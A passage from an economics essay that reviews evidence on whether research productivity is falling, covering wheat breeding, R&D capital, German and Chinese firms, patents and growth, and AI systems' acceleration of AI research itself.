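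For American agriculture, Alston and Pardey report that the stock of knowledge follows productivity much more closely than annual spending does. They also looked directly at what wheat breeders produce. Farmers planted 33 named varieties in 1919 and 186 in 2019. About four new varieties a year came into use in the 1920s, 20 to 30 between 1985 and 2004, and about 70 by the mid-2010s. The number of breeders has stayed at roughly 200 full-time scientists since the 1970s, so new varieties per breeder have increased.

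The knowledge stock for wheat rose almost fivefold between 1970 and 2017, from $22 million to $106 million, much faster than annual spending. Allowing for long lags therefore makes wheat breeders look less productive than a simple headcount does. Even so, new varieties per dollar of the stock fell only until the early 1990s, then levelled off, and rose after about 2000.

But a count of varieties does not show how much each one helps. Wheat yields have grown linearly, so their percentage growth has slowed while new varieties multiplied. Alston and Pardey reply that many new varieties prevent losses, either by replacing ones that pests have overcome or by suiting a particular local climate. If so, some breeding effort goes into maintaining yields, and Bloom and colleagues would count any increase in that effort as a fall in research productivity.

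Alston and Pardey also cite a review of 492 studies which found that the returns to agricultural research are as high as ever. But a 1 percent gain is worth more when the harvest is larger, so research can remain a good investment even if each such gain takes more scientists.

### Equipment as a separate input

Dividing all research spending by a wage counts equipment as if it were a number of researchers. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) instead treated research labour and research capital as separate inputs, with capital covering equipment from computers to the Large Hadron Collider. They estimated an elasticity of substitution between the two of 0.7 to 0.8. A value below 1 means they are complements, so extra researchers cannot easily make up for a lack of equipment.

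After accounting for both inputs, they found that US research productivity fluctuated around a constant level from 1968 to 2019. They concluded that research is short of capital rather than ideas.

Including equipment makes research productivity look worse than a headcount does, because research capital grew by 3.4 percent a year and research labour by only 2.1 percent. With equal weights, the combined input grew by about 2.7 percent. The main calculation still looks better because it measures output by patent applications, which grew by 3.2 percent a year. In a simpler comparison, Growiec and colleagues found that patent applications per effective researcher rose by 0.7 percent a year. But when they divided applications by the number of patents already in force, which gives a percentage rate of growth, output per effective researcher fell by 1.6 percent a year. They report, however, that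 two other measures, adjusted TFP growth and a count of breakthrough patents, largely confirm their main finding.

Ekerdt (2024), in *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth*, also found that labour and capital are complements in research. Inputs other than labour grew much faster than the research workforce, and Ekerdt attributes at least 77 percent of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to them. When complementary inputs grow at different rates, the slower one becomes a bottleneck and slows the growth of ideas, so measured research productivity can fall even if the problems are no harder. In Ekerdt's account the slower input is people, whereas Growiec and colleagues think equipment is scarce once they allow for the rising productivity of researchers, and the remedy depends on which account is right.

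### What could change the sign

The deflator, the choice of companies and the allowance for duplication, even combined, mostly change the size of the decline. For chips, the narrow definition gives a fall of 4.8 percent a year. Adding a percentage point to the wage growth used in the deflator reduces the fall to 3.8 percent. Also allowing for duplication, with a λ of 3/4, reduces it to 2.9 percent, at which rate research productivity would still halve every 24 years.

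A measured decline in research productivity can become an increase if it was small to begin with, as with cancer publications, or if economists count patents or wheat varieties instead of measuring output as percentage growth. Treating knowledge as a stock that depreciates can make research productivity constant rather than falling, but sustaining economic growth still requires a growing research effort.

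## Does the pattern hold in other fields and with other measures of ideas?

Bloom and colleagues lacked the research data to include fields such as solar panels and genome sequencing, some of which have improved very quickly. Fast improvement alone does not make a field a counterexample, since chips also improved quickly while their research productivity fell. A missing field would count against the paper only if its growth rate had risen as fast as its research, and nobody can check that without data on the research.

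In a 2023 review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence*, Matt Clancy notes that some of the measures in Bloom et al. cover new kinds of technology, which critics say are the main source of progress. Years of life saved include the gains from each new type of treatment, and a firm can raise its sales with any kind of technology.

### Firms in Germany, China and Japan

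Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, repeated the firm-level calculation for Germany and China, which helps test whether the decline is specific to the United States. They used the same rules for choosing firms and years. The German data run from 1992 to 2017 and include many small companies. The Chinese data run from 2001 to 2019 and cover publicly listed companies. The table gives average changes per year.

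| Output | Germany: effective researchers | Germany: research productivity | China: effective researchers | China: research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +3.8% | −7.8% | +21.4% | −27.3% |
| Employment | +2.8% | −7.0% | +24.0% | −15.4% |
| Sales per worker | +1.5% | −2.4% | +21.0% | −23.1% |
| Sales of new products | +4.9% | −3.7% | no data | no data |
| Stock-market value | no data | no data | +21.2% | −29.3% |

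The German results average −5.2 percent a year, almost the same as the figure for the whole US economy. But German firms added researchers slowly, so much of the decline came from slower growth in output. The growth rate of sales must have fallen by roughly 4 percent a year (7.8 − 3.8), for example from 6 percent to 4 percent over a decade. That could happen as firms age, without any change in ideas. Sales of new products are the closest measure of ideas. The growth rate of those sales rose by about 1.2 percent a year (4.9 − 3.7), but research grew faster. That result covers only 230 firms.

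In China, research productivity fell by an average of 23.8 percent a year, which would halve it every three years. This mostly reflects how little research Chinese companies did at the start. The share of firms doing any research rose from 40 percent in the first decade to 91 percent in the second. A company that grows fast with hardly any research looks very productive by this measure, and much less so once it does more research. Between 2010–2014 and 2015–2019, the decline slowed to 7.3 percent a year, within the American range.

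Results for Japan are less uniform. What's New Under the Sun describes a study by Miyagawa and Ishikawa of TFP growth per effective researcher from 1996 to 2015. This measure fell in manufacturing in all five countries studied (Japan, France, Germany, Britain and the United States). Results in information services were mixed, with a rise in Germany. Some individual Japanese industries also improved, and the overall decline across Japanese industries was not statistically significant.

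### Measures of science

Clancy's OECD review also covers attempts to measure scientific discovery more directly. The number of papers per author was stable for most of the twentieth century and has risen slightly since, so any decline must be in what each paper contributes. Several indicators suggest that this contribution has fallen. Before the 1970s, nearly 90 percent of Nobel prizes in science went to work published in the previous 20 years, compared with about half today. Staša Milojević counted the distinct phrases in equal-sized samples of paper titles and found that the number grew, at varying rates, from 1900 to about 2005 and then fell.

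These indicators are hard to interpret. A longer wait for a Nobel prize may mean that recent discoveries are less important, or that the backlog of older discoveries has grown while the number of prizes has stayed fixed. Fewer distinct phrases may mean that scientists are concentrating on fewer problems because each one takes more work, or that they follow fashion more closely. None of the indicators yields an annual rate of decline comparable to the 5 to 10 percent that Bloom and colleagues report.

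### From research to patents

Bloom and his coauthors infer the supply of ideas from growth in yields, sales or TFP. If good inventions stopped spreading through the economy, this method would show a fall in research productivity even though inventors were as successful as before. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines the link between research and patents separately from the link between patents and growth.

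They matched US patents to confidential Census records on American private-sector employers from 1977 to 2021. The broad coverage matters because the firm samples in the original paper came from listed companies and manufacturers, which now account for a smaller share of patents. Manufacturers' share fell from above 70 percent in the 1970s to 30 percent in the 2010s, and listed companies' share fell from 63 to 55 percent.

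Fort and colleagues measured research by firms' research spending. Because the surveys of that spending lean towards large manufacturers, they also used the payrolls of research laboratories, of professional and management offices, and of the whole firm. They adjusted all four measures for consumer prices instead of wages, arguing that a wage deflator would remove improvements in researchers' skill. Since wages tend to rise faster than prices, this choice makes measured research grow faster, which works against their conclusion.

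Research spending, measured this way, rose 2.9-fold, but patents per dollar of research also rose, to about 1.5 times their initial level. Among listed companies alone, patents per dollar ended below their initial level.

A patent can be trivial, so Fort and colleagues also counted "breakthrough" patents. These are the 5 percent whose text differs most from earlier patents while resembling later ones, a sign that other inventors built on them. Breakthroughs per dollar surged during the personal computer and internet boom, then fell back, but ended higher than they started.

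These ratios are averages. To see what additional research achieves, the authors tracked how a firm's patents change when its accumulated research changes. In the late 1970s, the elasticity was 0.26, so a firm that doubled its research could expect about 20 percent more patents (2^0.26 = 1.20). By 2012–2016, the elasticity had risen to 0.48, and a firm that doubled its research could expect about 40 percent more patents. Returns still diminish within a firm, but less steeply than before.

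Fort and colleagues then tested whether firms' patenting had declined for reasons unrelated to their own research. It had declined significantly in only two of 18 versions of the test. One of those two, however, used the most familiar measures, patents granted and research spending. In that version, patents grew much more slowly than firms' research alone would predict, and they accept that this gives some support to the view that patents are getting harder to find.

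### From patents to growth

Firms whose patent holdings grow faster also raise their sales per worker faster, and this link has strengthened. Over the five years from 1977 to 1982, an additional 10 percentage points of growth in a firm's patents went with 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker, compared with 3.7 points more from 2012 to 2017.

The growth that firms share regardless of their own patents rose until the early 1990s and then declined steadily. In the paper's breakdown of patenting firms' sales growth, which totalled 70 percentage points over the four decades, patents account for 19 points, employment for 26, and everything else for 25. Patents contributed between 1 and 4 points in every five-year period, while everything else added 8 points in 2002–2007 but subtracted 3 in 2007–2012 and 1 in 2012–2017.

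Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now gain less from one another's ideas. Companies with more than 10,000 employees held 59 percent of breakthrough patents in the 1990s and about 70 percent in the 2010s, and they may be better at shutting out rivals. Part of the decline could also be measurement error, because the data cover only sales by American establishments, and many firms that design products at home now make them abroad.

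### Can both findings be right?

Bloom and colleagues had already explained that they distrust patents because what counts as a patent has changed since the 1980s. American courts opened the way to software patents, and a new specialised appeals court made patents easier to defend. A firm could then get more patents out of the same research.

Fort and colleagues answer that their regressions allow for changes that affect all firms in a period, and that an increase in worthless patents should have weakened the link between patents and growth. These points support the elasticities more than the simple ratio of patents to dollars, which does not adjust for such changes. They also do not rule out that large research departments learned to patent more of their findings.

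Even if patents are a fair count of ideas, the two findings are compatible:

growth per unit of research = patents per unit of research × growth per patent

In Fort and colleagues' data, research spending rose 2.9-fold and patents per dollar rose 1.5-fold, so patents rose about 4.4-fold. Sales per worker grew at a roughly constant rate. Growth per patent therefore fell by a factor of about 4.4, and growth per dollar of research fell by a factor of 2.9, or about 3 percent a year. Their data show the decline that Bloom and colleagues describe, but at a slower rate.

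This is compatible with the strengthening link between patents and growth, because that link is between percentages. A firm with 100 patents needs ten more to raise its holdings by 10 percent, while a firm with 440 needs 44 more. If both get the same increase in sales, the link has not weakened, but each of the second firm's new patents adds less than a quarter as much. The test could also miss a loss of value common to all patents, because the regressions assign changes shared by every firm to "everything else".

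The dispute is partly about what counts as an idea. A patent that adds less growth contains less of an idea under Bloom and colleagues' proportional definition. Fort and colleagues treat the patent itself as the idea and look for the problem in the wider economy. They concede that more patents per dollar need not mean faster percentage growth in the stock of ideas, but they find that the total stock of patents has grown faster over the period, with large swings.

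An essay in Asterisk magazine on the 2025 version of the study favours the explanation that markets have become worse at rewarding invention. It points out that share prices respond less to the average new patent than they used to, even though breakthroughs per dollar have increased. But share prices would also respond less if the average patent had become less important. The essay's better evidence comes from Decker and colleagues, who found that productivity within the average American firm grew as fast as before while less productive firms gained market share.

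### How returns can rise while growth per researcher falls

Ando and colleagues object that if research productivity were falling by 8 to 10 percent a year, managers should have noticed and cut their research budgets, but companies have spent more. This objection doesn't account for the size of the market. A 1 percent improvement is worth more to a company with larger sales, just as it is worth more on a larger harvest.

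Their estimates for manufacturing are harder to dismiss. Between 1976 and 2018, the revenue that a firm gained from an additional dollar of accumulated research roughly doubled, whether they assumed that knowledge loses 10 or 30 percent of its value each year. To explain this, they used a standard condition for investment, under which a firm keeps adding research until

return on research = price of research × (interest rate + rate of obsolescence)

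Interest rates and the after-tax cost of research both fell, so Ando and colleagues infer that obsolescence rose. For example, if the interest rate drops from 5 to 3 percent while obsolescence rises from 10 to 25 percent, the return needed to make research worthwhile rises from 15 to 28 percent. Firms earn more each year from a discovery because they expect it to become obsolete sooner.

Their explanation is rivalry. Toyota dropped research on battery-electric cars when competitors pulled ahead, and VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, lost its lead to Lotus in 1983. Suppose two rivals each spend $10 million on a new product, and each product brings in $15 million, with $12 million from the other firm's customers and $3 million from new demand. Each firm earns a 50 percent return on its own project, but together they have spent $20 million to expand the market by $6 million,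 and growth per researcher is low.

The example exaggerates the waste, because customers who switch usually get a better product, and that improvement should appear in TFP. Ando and colleagues also infer most of the rise in obsolescence instead of observing it. Still, returns within firms can rise while the ratio of growth to research falls, because a firm's return includes what it takes from its rivals.

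### AI research as a test case

Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 thesis, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, applied the method to machine learning. He measured research by the number of people publishing on a topic and progress by scores on standard tests, including 56 in computer vision alone. According to What's New Under the Sun, the number of computer vision researchers rose about tenfold with no visible increase in the rate of progress, and language processing showed the same pattern.

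Progress has since sped up. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributes it to reasoning models. Faster progress does not necessarily mean higher research productivity, because developers also did far more research. That increase has become hard to measure now that AI systems do part of the research.

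The clearest example comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate is also uncertain, since it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

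Research staff now direct AI systems that do much of the work, so growth per human researcher can rise even if ideas have not become easier to find. If progress doubles with an unchanged staff, this measure doubles too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

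Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated AI's unobserved contribution to research labour. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only algorithms are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows at its old rate, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Each further improvement is also harder to find, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that the current labour multiple is about 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic staff informally report.

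On those numbers, progress per unit of research labour fell fivefold while progress per employee rose. Cotra assumes that ideas are getting harder to find, so the calculation cannot prove it, but it shows how counting employees instead of research labour could reverse the sign of the result. The assumption about computing power matters too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its experiments along with its labour, which would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In the model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Ten times the labour then gives 3.5 times the progress if computing power stays fixed, and 10 times if computing power also rises tenfold.

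Dividing spending by a wage would not solve the problem, because money spent on computing would be converted into research time at a human researcher's wage. When an AI system does a week of a researcher's work for a few dollars, that work is counted as only minutes of research.

### What more AI researchers would do for growth

If Bloom and colleagues are right, AI systems that do research raise growth, but their effort has to keep expanding. With an aggregate β of just over 3, sustaining TFP growth of 3 percent a year would take research effort that grows by 9 to 10 percent a year, doubling every seven or eight years. The number of human researchers cannot grow that fast for long. The number of AI systems might, because a company can run more copies as it obtains more computing power, which loosens the limit that population growth sets in the semi-endogenous model.

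Fort and colleagues' results suggest a different limit. The Economic Innovation Group, where their coauthor Nathan Goldschlag works, argues in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* that millions of artificial geniuses might not produce a boom if what happens after invention is holding back growth. It suggests several possible causes, including ideas spreading more slowly from leading firms to the rest, a slower-growing workforce that produces fewer start-ups, and large companies using political connections to block competitors. It accepts that AI could still raise growth in other ways, such as by making services cheaper. Anthropic's faster progress is not evidence against this view, because a model's test scores can rise before any customers change how they work.

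In Fort and colleagues' breakdown, patents account for 19 points of patenting firms' sales growth over 40 years, or about half a point a year. If AI had doubled that contribution and changed nothing else, these firms' sales would have grown about half a point a year faster. This estimate leaves out what firms gain from one another's inventions, which Fort and colleagues suspect has shrunk.
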